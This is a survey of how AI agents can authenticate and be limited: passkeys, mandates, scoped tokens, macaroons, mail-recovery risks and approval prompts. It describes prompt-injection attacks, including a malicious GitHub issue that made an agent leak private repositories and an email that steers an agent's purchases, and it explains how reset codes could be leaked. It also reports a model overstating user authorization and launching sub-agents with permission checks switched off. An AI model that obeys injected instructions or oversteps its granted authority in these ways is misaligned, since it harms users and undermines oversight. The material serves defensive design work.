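Passkeys use the same idea to sign people in. When someone registers with a site, their phone, computer or security key creates a key pair for that site alone. The site stores the public key. At each sign-in the site sends a random challenge, the person touches a sensor or enters a PIN, and the device signs the challenge.

The browser, rather than the employee, gives the device the address of the site requesting a passkey. If a fake travel site fools the employee, the device finds no passkey for that site's address, so the employee can't hand over the right credential by mistake, as they could with a typed code.

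The device also signs a flag indicating that someone was present, and can add another indicating that it verified the person, for instance by fingerprint. According to Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an agent working alone can't use passkeys because each use needs a human gesture and a program can't register a passkey by itself. If the employee is at the desk, the assistant can go to the sign-in page and let the employee make the gesture, but this doesn't work when the employee is away, such as overnight.

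A programmer could write a software passkey that sets the presence flag when nobody is there, and a site that allows passkeys from any maker would probably accept it. An agent using that passkey would be signing a false statement that a person had taken part, and the site would again be unable to tell the agent from the employee.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposes a design that gives agents most of the properties of passkeys without requiring a touch for every request. Because an attacker may control the agent, meaning the model-driven process and every program it starts, the design gives it no keys. A separate program called the runtime launches the agent and manages its network connections. A background program, the Agent Authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs with them. The runtime gives the Agent Authenticator the service's address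 from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey, so an injected instruction can't get a signature meant for the mail host while the agent is connected to a fake site.

**Registration.** To register the assistant with the mail host, the software and the employee go through these steps.

1. The runtime asks the mail host to register an agent, and the host replies with a random number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for this host alone. It also produces an attestation that includes the random number, so that nobody can substitute an old one.
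3. The authenticator shows the employee a plain-language draft of the assistant's mandate, a statement of what the assistant may do and until when.
4. The employee signs the mandate with a passkey. The design uses the mandate's hash as the passkey challenge, so existing passkeys work without changes.
5. The mail host checks the attestation, the signature and the mandate. It then links the agent's public key to the employee's account as a separate credential, which it can cancel without affecting the employee's own sign-in.

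**Sign-in.** When the assistant later needs to read mail, the host sends a new challenge. The authenticator checks that the mandate is still valid and covers this host and action. It then signs the challenge together with the host's address, the requested action and a counter that goes up each time. It also replaces the passkey's presence flag with one indicating that the agent is acting within its mandate. If the counter has not gone up, the host treats the key as cloned and cancels the credential. Otherwise it issues a short-lived token that DPoP ties to the agent's key.

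**Approval of a risky action.** Suppose the mandate requires approval for any email to a new address. The authenticator sends a summary of the email to the employee's phone, and the employee approves it with a passkey. The signature is better evidence of intent than a fresh sign-in because it covers a hash of the data for this one action, which also prevents anyone from reusing it for another email.

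The passkey still signs only a hash. The employee reads whatever text the surrounding software displays, so the approval is only as reliable as that software. Ganesan also says user studies are needed to find out whether people review such prompts carefully.

The mail host receives an assurance level with each signature, so it doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's attestation format.

| Level | How the agent's key is protected | Example |
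|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only | A key in an ordinary file |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or cloud workload identity alone | A server with a SPIFFE credential and no other evidence |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, with the agent's software outside it | A laptop with a security chip |
| AL3 | A hardware-protected environment that also isolates and measures the agent's software | A confidential-computing server in the cloud |

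A service could then require, say, AL2 and human approval before an agent publishes software. These levels rate how well a key is protected, as do the device levels of Hilbig and colleagues, whereas NIST's levels for people rate a sign-in.

Ganesan has not built a full Agent Authenticator, and there are no measurements of its speed, ease of use or resistance to attack. Ganesan does review five real incidents and judges that the design would have blocked three and contained two. In one of the three, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. The judgment is plausible for agent keys kept in hardware, but developers would still have lost any ordinary passwords or tokens they kept on disk.

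On laptops, a security chip stops anyone from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator therefore has to check in software that the request came from a process it launched, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check.

*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a more modest design that already runs, a website that agents can sign in to under their own names. The user asks a key server for a delegation and chooses how far to trust the agent. The server creates a session key and gives it to that agent only once. At sign-in, the website displays a random number, and the agent returns a code computed from the number and the session key. The website gets the same key from the key server, repeats the calculation and compares the results.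 In the paper's example, an agent with low trust gets five-minute sessions and one with high trust gets two-hour sessions.

This prototype shows that an unattended agent can answer a challenge without the user's password. It is less strict than a passkey because the website and the key server both hold the agent's key. The website was also built for the prototype, so the prototype doesn't show whether existing shops would adopt such a system.

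### Keeping credentials away from the model

In the Agent Authenticator, a custodian holds the credential and the model never sees it. Other designs do the same for ordinary API keys. The agent sends its request without a key to a separate program called a proxy, which checks the destination, adds the key and passes the request on. This prevents an injected message from getting the model to reveal the key, which could happen if the key were in the text the model reads.

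Some tools change only where the key is stored. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) introduces a wrapper for MCP servers from the security company Astrix. When the server starts, the wrapper fetches the key from a vault, a protected storage service, and passes it to the server as an environment variable, a value that a program receives at launch. Skverer writes that this leaves no exposed secrets on the machine. This is true of the configuration files, but the running server still has the key, and other programs under the same user account can often read it. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper also doesn't narrow what the key permits or shorten its life, although a vault can replace keys automatically.

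Ganesan similarly criticizes vaults and proxies in general because the secrets they protect are still bearer credentials. For older services that accept only bearer credentials, the Agent Authenticator would itself act as a custodian, but it would record those actions at AL1 at most.

A custodian also gives attackers another route in, and it may hold the keys to hundreds of customers' accounts. It needs to authenticate the agents that call it, because otherwise any program that can reach it can use the keys without seeing them.

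### Standards in progress

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced a working group on agents. It is studying how people can delegate actions to agents without giving up phishing-resistant sign-in, and how to distinguish actions the user starts from those the agent starts. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and one vice-chair comes from Amazon, which has been trying to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store. According to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, agents should be able to sign in for people without holding their raw credentials, and people should be able to see and revoke the permissions they have granted. A parallel group on payments, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard.

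At the IETF, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues was due to expire on October 1, 2026, but Ganesan cites a successor that the WIMSE working group has taken up. Otsuka and colleagues, reviewing the proposal in April, found that its security sections were still unwritten. Ganesan also describes three competing or complementary drafts:

- AAuth, by Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, gives each agent its own key and has it sign every request.
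- The prove-transform-verify protocol uses a security chip to attest to the agent's model and policy.
- Condition-bounded credentials keep a key in a security chip and allow its use only while a verified user is present at the machine. This would suit an employee working alongside an assistant, but not an assistant working overnight.

All of these are works in progress, and the IETF may change or drop them.

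NIST's project on agent identity is meant to demonstrate how organizations can apply existing standards. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists the standards under consideration, which include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The project's second blog post, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on October 27. NIST had said in August that the post would cover the identity and authorization principles that a durable design needs. The principles are a step toward the project's practical output, for which NIST plans an online resource hub and further publications.

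### What agents use today

Most agents are still far from using hardware keys and signed mandates. The most widely cited evidence is Skverer's October 2025 study for Astrix, which examined how open-source MCP servers get access to other services. Ganesan and others repeat its main figures. Of the 5,205 servers, 88% need a credential, 53% depend on long-lived secrets (static keys or personal access tokens), and only 8.5% use OAuth.

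Skverer's account of the method gives reason for some caution. The researchers searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and downloaded the README files of 5,205 projects, in which developers explain how to install and use their programs. A language model then classified the credentials mentioned in each file. About 30% of the projects turned out not to be real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 servers.

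The model also classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown" because they mentioned credentials of no clear type. Together with the 53% and the 8.5%, these make up the 88%. Without the unknown servers, static credentials account for about 86% of the rest and OAuth for about 14%. Skverer warns that the model's classification of whether a server needs credentials at all is probably inaccurate, and that the sample leans toward popular projects.

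The study counted projects without measuring how much each was used. One OAuth server from a large company may handle more requests than a thousand hobby projects, so the study can't show what share of agents' actions rely on static keys. It also can't show how carefully people store those keys. It does support the narrower conclusion that developers who published MCP servers in 2025 mostly expected users to supply a long-lived secret.

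Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives one reason MCP servers still ask for API keys. MCP added OAuth in March 2025, but many of the services behind the servers don't support it, so an MCP developer can't fix the problem alone. Skverer found that 79% of the servers that use API keys receive them through environment variables, which people often set in a plain configuration file.

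Ganesan cites a 2026 survey by the security company GitGuardian, which found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public GitHub projects in 2025. A small share of these, 24,008, were in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of those, about 9%, were valid. The survey counts only secrets that people published by accident, so it provides little information about keys stored on private machines.

### A steered agent still passes every check

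In 2025 someone posted a malicious issue, a kind of bug report, in a public GitHub project. An agent that read it copied the contents of private projects into a public page. According to Ganesan, the cause was a single token that covered every project the agent's user could reach. The attacker didn't need to steal the token, because the agent already had access and followed the attacker's instructions.

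Stronger authentication alone would not have prevented this. Even if the agent had its own workload identity, a key in protected hardware, an attested environment and tokens tied to its key by DPoP, the attacker would still have been choosing what it did. GitHub could have confirmed only that the right copy of the right product was calling from an unmodified machine, on behalf of someone who had authorized it. DPoP stops a thief from using someone else's token, but here the rightful holder sent the requests.

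Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Attestation has the same limit. Ganesan concedes that an attacker who controls what an agent reads can still misuse any service that the mandate permits. Ganesan's design would have contained the GitHub attack because the mandate would have listed the projects the agent could use, not because the agent had proved its identity.

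Authentication still helps afterward. The Agent Authenticator signs a record of each request it approves or refuses and links each record to the one before, so nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. An investigator of the Rotterdam contract could establish that the employee's assistant sent the email, not a thief with a copied token. The investigator could not tell from the record that a stranger's message had prompted the email, unless someone had also kept the text the assistant read.

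## Limiting what a delegated credential can do

Ganesan blames the 2025 GitHub attack on one broad token. If the token had covered only the public project, the agent would have had no access to private projects, even if it had obeyed every injected instruction. GitHub offers tokens limited to chosen projects. A token for all projects only has to be set up once, but whoever creates a limited one has to know beforehand which projects the agent will need and update the token whenever that changes.

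Computer scientists have taught the principle of least privilege, which is to grant no more access than a job requires, since the 1970s. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at several levels, and the Rotterdam trip has an example of each. The assistant needs a mail-search tool, but only while it looks for the invitation, not while it pays for a ticket. Its searches should cover only messages from the host. The model should receive only the venue and the times from the thread. If the assistant hands the ticket search to another agent, that agent needs no mail access.

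The common agent frameworks audited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default they don't check whether each call is authorized.

### Choosing limits before there is a plan

A company can find out what permissions its payroll program needs by reading the program. That doesn't work for an agent, because an agent often chooses an operation only after seeing the results of earlier ones (Zhou and Zhang, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026).

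Zhou and Zhang add that the plan itself decides how much permission an agent needs. Let Π be the set of plans that would do the job well enough, A(π) the permissions that a plan π needs, and G the permissions the agent already has. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G

and ask for more only if there is no such plan. To find the venue, for example, the assistant could search the mailbox for the host's invitation, or it could upload the whole mailbox to an outside summarizing service. A system that granted exactly what the upload needs would follow least privilege to the letter and still expose every message for no reason.

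Current models don't reliably choose the plan that needs the fewest privileges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have been enough. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the Model Context Protocol's advice is to start with minimal scopes and request more when needed. That is sensible, but the person still has to judge each request.

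### The trip with broad scopes, and with a structured request

Suppose the assistant requests two scopes, "read mail" and "make payments", and the employee agrees. It can now read payslips and medical letters as well as the invitation. It can also pay anyone any amount the card allows, for as long as it can renew its token.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension standardized in 2023, lets the assistant ask for something more precise. It sends the authorization server a list of structured objects in place of short labels, or alongside them. With invented field names for a railway ticket, the list might look like this:

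```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "ticket_payment",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "payee": "rail.example",
    "max_total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "250.00" },
    "valid_until": "2026-10-03T18:00:00Z"
  }
]
```

The authorization server shows the employee these details and, if the employee agrees, ties them to the token. The payment service then compares each payment with the approved details.

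| What the assistant tries | "Make payments" | Structured request |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the railway €184 for the right ticket | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay a stranger €184 | Allowed | Refused: wrong payee |
| Pay the railway €900 | Allowed | Refused: over the ceiling |
| Buy the €184 ticket twice | Allowed | Refused the second time, if the service keeps a running total |
| Buy a ticket a week later | Allowed | Refused: expired |
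| Pay the railway €184 for the wrong day | Allowed | Allowed |

A structured request limits the loss but does not ensure that the assistant does what the employee wanted. It also works only if the service defines the `type` and enforces its fields.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond OAuth* that an OAuth scope names an operator, such as "transfer", whereas a task implies an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". They concede that structured requests can carry the amount and the payee, but then each call needs its own approval. Some values also aren't known when the person approves. For example, nobody can write "a quarter of my Citi balance" as a fixed sum before looking up the balance. A spending limit avoids that problem but is less precise, because someone who asks an agent to pay $100 under a $500 limit has not agreed to a payment of $499.

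The ceiling is still a good tradeoff for the Rotterdam trip. The employee doesn't know the fare beforehand and would accept any reasonable one, so a range is closer to what they want than an exact figure.

### Signed mandates for payments

A structured request leaves a record at the authorization server, but a shop or card company may be unable to check that record. Payment protocols for agents use a mandate instead. The account holder signs it, so anyone with their public key can check it later. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has one form of mandate for a person who is present and signs the exact basket and price, and another for a person who is away and has signed conditions in advance.

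In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe how such a grant could govern a single payment. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment technology, and they illustrate the design with a scenario rather than measurements. In their scheme, an agent's payment goes through these steps.

1. A person with the authority to spend signs a grant. It names the agent, the purpose, the permitted payees and payment methods, a limit for each payment, a total limit and a period.
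2. The agent proposes a payment. The system computes a hash over its exact details, including payer, payee, amount, currency, fees and validity period, so that any material change produces a different hash.
3. Ordinary rule-checking code, with no language model in it, compares the payment with the grant and the company's policies.
4. The system sets the amount aside from the total limit, so that two simultaneous payments can't both spend the same money.
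5. It issues a credential for this one payment. The credential soon expires, and the payment system accepts it only once.

The agent can make payments within the limits without a person's approval. If a payment goes to a new payee, is for a higher amount, or can't be reversed, a person must approve the exact hash of that payment with a biometric check. The credential that keeps the agent signed in lets it propose payments but not make them.

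Ganesan's mandate for the Agent Authenticator also covers actions other than payments. It lists them in a structured request format and specifies whether the agent may delegate any of them.

Signed limits on what an assistant may do would help settle who bears a loss. If the assistant pays a stranger, the signed mandate is evidence that the employee never authorized the payment. If the assistant buys a ticket for the wrong week at a permitted price, the mandate counts against the employee because the purchase was within the limits.

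### Passing on less than one holds

Agents increasingly delegate parts of their work to other agents. The assistant might give the fare search to a sub-agent, which needs some authority at the travel site but much less than the assistant has. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* defines attenuation as limiting a delegate to a subset of the delegator's authority.

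*Bounded Agents* (2026) states the rule as a formula. A scope S has permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D, and a set X of actions that the agent must not combine. Delegation from scope S₁ to requested scope S₂ gives

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each delegation in a chain can remove permissions or add restrictions, but not the reverse. For example, an assistant might be allowed to read mail, search fares and buy tickets, but need fresh approval to buy a ticket after reading mail. If a sub-agent requests permission to search fares, buy tickets and cancel bookings, it gets only the first two, because the assistant never had permission to cancel. The sub-agent also inherits the restriction on buying after reading mail, although this has no effect because it can't read mail.

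The formula gives the correct result, but a service also needs a way to tell that nobody along the chain cheated. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, make this check possible with a keyed hash, HMAC, which anyone holding the key can compute and nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose the travel site has a secret key K.

1. The site creates a token with an identifier, id, and computes T₀ = HMAC(K, id).
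2. It adds a restriction, called a caveat, c₁ = "spend at most €250", and computes T₁ = HMAC(T₀, c₁). It gives the assistant id, c₁ and T₁, and keeps T₀.
3. The assistant adds c₂ = "search fares only" and computes T₂ = HMAC(T₁, c₂). It gives the sub-agent id, c₁, c₂ and T₂. It doesn't have to contact the site.
4. The sub-agent sends all of this with its search. The site looks up K, repeats the three calculations and compares its result with T₂. If they match, it checks that the request obeys both caveats.

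To buy a ticket, a sub-agent would have to remove c₂, which requires T₁, and it can't recover T₁ from T₂. Adding a looser caveat, such as "spend at most €1,000", doesn't help because the site enforces every caveat, so the stricter limit still applies. Even though the site has no record of the sub-agent, it can therefore trust a restriction that the assistant wrote.

Macaroons also have weaknesses. Only a party with K can check one, so the travel site can't pass it to an airline to check. A plain macaroon is a bearer credential, so a thief can use it within its caveats. The assistant could also send T₁ by mistake instead of T₂.

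Every attenuation scheme also needs a way to determine which of two permissions is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this ordering differs from one field to the next. Permission names are a poor guide to it. For example, *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that in Microsoft's Outlook, `Mail.Read` looks like a part of `Mail.ReadWrite` but isn't.

In the coding-agent design of *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software around the model limits the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project text or tool output, so nothing planted there can raise the limit. Each sub-agent then receives a share of the authority within that limit. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains the delegating model to request less authority for its sub-agents. In its case study on a disputed land boundary, the trained model gave an image analyst,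 a survey analyst and a legal analyst only the tools and files that each needed, and the team still finished the task. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the approach works.

Attenuation also doesn't enforce a limit shared by several sub-agents. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and asks two sub-agents to buy it, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. On the Rotterdam trip, one sub-agent might buy a train ticket while another books a flight. The remedy is a shared record in which each sub-agent checks the limit and reserves its purchase, in a single step, before buying. Retries can also cause duplicate purchases. After a timeout, ordinary software repeats the same request with the same identifier, so the service can discard the duplicate. An agent may instead try a different airline, which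 has no record of the first request.

Transaction tokens, a draft IETF standard, apply to requests that pass between systems inside an organization. When the assistant books through the employer's travel-management application, that application may call the expense system, which calls the finance system. If each system forwards the assistant's access token, they all hold a credential for everything that token permits. With transaction tokens, a service at the entrance exchanges the access token for a transaction token, a signed statement about this one booking that includes a unique number, the employee's identity and details such as the €184 price. The systems behind it pass the transaction token along unchanged, so the finance system can refuse a request for €1,840. The transaction token expires quickly and doesn't work outside the organization. NIST lists transaction tokens among the specifications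 that could help narrow authority along chains of people and agents. They wouldn't cover the public travel site, which is outside the employer's systems.

### Working out the limits from the task

Someone has to fill in the limits in all these formats, and few employees will write out payees and expiry times for every task. Several research groups have therefore tried to derive the limits from the task.

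South and colleagues separate task scoping, which limits the work an agent may do ("draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which limits the files, accounts and tools it may use. They prefer to enforce resource limits, because ordinary software can check a list of folders exactly, while a phrase such as "private emails" means different things in different contexts. They propose that users describe the limits in a sentence, for example that the agent may use the "projectAlpha" directories but no financial folders. A language model would translate the sentence into formal rules, which the user would review and correct. They leave testing the translation to future work.

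El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, tested a way to check an agent's tool requests against the user's task. A trusted program captures the user's request and forwards it to the authorization server. When the agent asks for a tool, a language model at the server judges whether the task requires it. The researchers had a model write tasks for tools from 12 real MCP servers, then mixed correct tool requests with wrong ones. These are the results for tasks that need one, two or three tools.

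| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Granted requests that the task needed | Needed tools that the server granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 81% | 57% |

A task usually fails if the server refuses even one necessary tool. If the server grants each needed tool 57% of the time, it grants all three tools for a three-tool task only about 19% of the time, a failure rate of about 81%. The measured false-negative rate for three-tool tasks is close to that, at 0.78. On a public set of tasks that describe each step more explicitly, the server granted 86% of the needed tools, so some of the difficulty comes from vague instructions, which people do give agents. The wrong requests were also picked at random, and a real attacker would choose more plausible ones.

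MiniScope, built by Zhu and colleagues, chooses an agent's scopes without relying on the language model. It uses a service's documentation to determine which scopes permit which methods (the individual calls the service offers). The agent submits a plan, and an optimization program chooses the set of scopes that covers every call in the plan with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight increases with the number of methods it permits. The choice isn't obvious because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be authorized in more than one way. MiniScope then asks the user for any scope the agent doesn't yet have and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

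The researchers compared it with language models that had the same information and an instruction to apply least privilege. On made-up requests for ten real applications, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The extra checking added 1–6% to the running time. The researchers also examined the ready-made connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found six that requested more access than they used. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes covering 50 methods when it needed only 32, and its calendar connection requested scopes covering 12 when it needed only 5. The Gmail scopes allowed changing and deleting messages, although the interface advertised only reading.

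The number of methods a scope opens is a crude measure of its danger. Google's scope for reading only public calendar events opens more methods than its scope for reading all events, so when either would serve, MiniScope would by default choose the one that exposes private events. Developers can substitute another cost measure, but then the choice of scopes depends on their judgment. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* observes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best choice is unique. MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a scope, so an assistant allowed to send mail could send the Rotterdam contract.

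PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, is meant to close that gap. Each service involved receives the user's task and uses a language model once to translate it into a formula for the call it expects. For "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", Chase derives a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it on the way. If Citi reports $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but asks the user about a payment of $101 or one to anyone else.

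In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had tampered with, for instance by changing an amount or a recipient. Those results come from the researchers' own benchmark and rest on strong assumptions. The user's task must be unambiguous, the user must review it before sending it, and every service must run a language model that translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that ambiguity is a separate problem, and that OAuth would over-grant even for a perfectly clear task. They are right, but the need for a clear task still limits PAuth's use for an employee who forwards a thread with the words "sort this out". Each service can also read the task, which can reveal private details such as a job interview.

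*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging authorization systems by how often they wrongly refuse requests and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they stop. By those measures, MiniScope is the most practical of the three tested systems because it works with scopes that services already have. PAuth offers the tightest limits, but services must change to use it.

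### What access to a mailbox is worth

Mail needs special treatment because permission to read it can also give an agent access to unrelated accounts.

1. Many services restore access to an account for anyone who can open a link or read a code sent to its registered mailbox.
2. An agent with full access to that mailbox can read those links and codes.
3. A person who steers the agent can have it use them or pass them on.
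4. Full mail access therefore amounts to authority over every account that recovers through the mailbox.
5. Nobody who lets an assistant look for an invitation means to grant that, so recovery should be outside any agent's scope.

Strong evidence supports the opening claim. Li and colleagues found that the mailbox alone was enough at about four in five of the sites they examined, and Wang and colleagues found similar results in 2024 for accounts without a second factor.

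An attacker who steers the assistant must also get the reset code out. If the assistant can only read mail and show text to the employee, the attacker has no way to receive the code. But the attacker can request the reset from their own computer and needs only a few digits back, which the assistant could send in an email, an invitation to an outside guest, or the address of a web page it visits. An assistant that can read mail and browse the web can therefore leak the code. One defense is to forbid combining such abilities, as *Bounded Agents* does through its set X. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* similarly proposes combining a ceiling for the agent's role and a classification of its task with a list of forbidden combinations.

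**Filtered mail.** If the mail host hides recovery messages from the agent, the agent can't read the codes and the argument fails. The filter has to run at the host, because an attacker could override an instruction telling the agent not to look. It must also be nearly perfect, because reset emails come from thousands of services in many languages, and an attacker can choose a service whose emails the filter doesn't recognize. A filter that guesses from the wording would protect much less than its average accuracy suggests. A header that services add to their own reset emails, as Li and colleagues proposed, would be more reliable for the services that adopt it.

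The employee can register a different mailbox for account recovery and never connect the assistant to it. The assistant then can't use recovery messages to get into the employee's other accounts. But the employee has to change the address at every service, and some services use one address for everything. People also seldom open a second mailbox, so they may miss a warning sent there. If the second mailbox can itself be recovered through the first, the assistant can still get into those accounts.

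When an account has a second factor, an attacker usually needs more than access to the mailbox. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a second factor kept someone with only the mailbox out of most sites. This protection disappears if the assistant runs on the employee's phone and can also read texted codes. It is weaker where support staff will remove a lost factor for anyone who emails from the right address.

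Executives have long let secretaries read their mail, which gives a secretary the same power. Employers accept this because the secretary is answerable for using that power and would probably find it odd if a stranger's email asked for a reset code. People also want their AI assistants to fetch sign-in codes, but an assistant that needs to get into another account should have its own credential there, which the employee can limit and cancel, instead of signing in as the employee.

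The argument therefore applies fully to accounts that have no second factor and recover through the connected mailbox, and partly to many others. That is enough to justify the rule, because recovery messages are such a small share of mail that an assistant is almost as useful without them. The rule should also cover the settings that control where recovery messages go, such as the recovery address and phone number, and the mailbox's forwarding rules.

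### Asking the person

When no rule settles whether the assistant may do something, the software can ask the employee, who may notice something odd and stop an action that would have passed every technical check. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email says to delete it after replying. When the agent adds deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for full Gmail access to send and delete messages. The user, who wanted only a reply, can refuse. This works only if the user notices the word "delete" in a request that otherwise looks expected.

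Products differ in how often they ask the user for approval. In late 2025, according to Zhu and colleagues, Claude asked before every call to a tool from a user's own MCP server, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only before risky actions, and the ready-made connections in ChatGPT and Claude asked once at the start. Asking every time catches more harmful actions but constantly interrupts the user. Asking only about risky actions requires the software to recognize them, and South and colleagues warn that its mistakes will cause either needless prompts or unnoticed harm.

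The common worry about approval prompts is that people stop reading them. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo compare the danger with MFA bombing, in which attackers send a victim one sign-in prompt after another until the victim approves one. MFA bombing shows that people do approve things they didn't ask for. But attackers send those prompts to wear someone down, while most of an agent's prompts are legitimate, which could make approving them even more of a habit.

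There is less direct evidence about agents. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, roughly 500 requests, and found that users would have to confirm between 18% and 60% of them, depending on how cautious they were. That comes to about one to three prompts a day for a single application. But the users were programs following fixed strategies or a language model playing a person, so the simulation measures how often users would be prompted but not how carefully people would read the prompts. Sharma and colleagues write that users who can't check a stream of low-level calls turn on automatic approval. That is plausible, but showing how often they let a harmful action through would require a study of real users.

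Several researchers propose asking people for fewer approvals, each covering more. Sharma and colleagues compare their approach to buying a house, where the buyer signs one contract and an escrow company carries out its steps without asking about each. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and requesting any wider access separately. One approval would then cover all the calls that carry out the same decision, for as long as its conditions hold.

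For the Rotterdam trip, the assistant could start with permission to read the calendar, the host's messages and public timetables, but not to change or buy anything. It would then present one plan, such as taking the 07:12 train on Tuesday and returning on Wednesday evening for €184 in total, with both days blocked in the calendar. The employee would approve the plan, and the authorization server would issue tokens for only those purchases and calendar entries. This suits agents well because the employee can judge a specific plan.

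By the time the assistant presents its plan, it has read other people's messages, and one of them may have shaped the plan. A stranger's email could have suggested a "preferred booking partner" with a convincing name, and the employee would see nothing unusual in the itinerary. Limits that the employee sets before the assistant reads anything, such as the €250 maximum and a list of known travel companies, would catch that substitution even if the employee missed it. The list would also block a legitimate company that nobody had thought to include. If the 07:12 sells out between the approval and the purchase, the assistant has to present a new plan, and at three in the morning it would have to wait until the employee wakes up.

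## How takeover of an agent differs from takeover of a person's account

Suppose the assistant books through the "preferred booking partner" that a stranger's email suggested. The stranger has then decided where the money goes without stealing a password or copying a token. The employee signed in properly, and the assistant used its own key.

In an account takeover, an attacker obtains a credential and can then sign in to someone else's account or hold a session in it. In an agent takeover, the agent already has the person's credential, so the attacker only has to influence what the agent reads to steer it. The steering may last for a single action, after which the agent goes back to its normal work.

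### Stolen tokens, malicious agents and overreach

Stealing the assistant's token is a form of account takeover. The thief sends requests from another computer and can do whatever the token's scope allows. DPoP blocks these requests by tying the token to a key the assistant holds, but it doesn't stop an attacker who manipulates the assistant into sending requests itself.

A malicious agent or tool is built to serve an attacker, or its maker later changes it to do so. OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes demonstrations in which an MCP server with an innocent purpose, such as supplying a random daily fact, later began to take data or manipulate other tools. An assistant that is not itself malicious could be taken over through such a server, because its model reads the server's tool descriptions and may follow instructions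 in them.

Agents also exceed their authority when there is no attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 report about the two models, notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what the user had authorized in order to finish a task and, in fewer than 0.01% of cases, launched sub-agents with their permission checks switched off.

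These problems need different fixes. Canceling a stolen token shuts out the thief, and removing a malicious agent ends its access. An agent that oversteps on its own needs tighter limits or a better model. After an agent takeover, replacing the token does little if the email that steered the agent is still in the mailbox, because the agent may read it again.

### How attackers get into people's accounts

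Most attacks on accounts are impersonal. Bots try passwords from old data breaches on millions of accounts, and phishers lure people to fake sign-in pages. Far fewer attackers pick a particular victim and put time into the attempt.

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied the extra proof that Google asks for when a sign-in looks suspicious. They compared Google's sign-in logs for February to May 2018 with lists of stolen passwords and other records of attacks. They found 300,000 challenges shown to bots, 50,867 shown to phishers, and 453 shown to attackers who had targeted 214 particular accounts. The table gives the share of challenges that the attackers did not pass.

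| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Two attempts, both failed |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code sent to a backup mailbox | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Naming the registered phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the place of the last sign-in | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

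The security-key figures are based on very few attempts. Questions worked poorly against phishers because a fake page can ask the victim the same questions. Doerfler and colleagues think phone prompts worked better than texted codes because a prompt shows the type and location of the device trying to sign in, while a code arrives without context.

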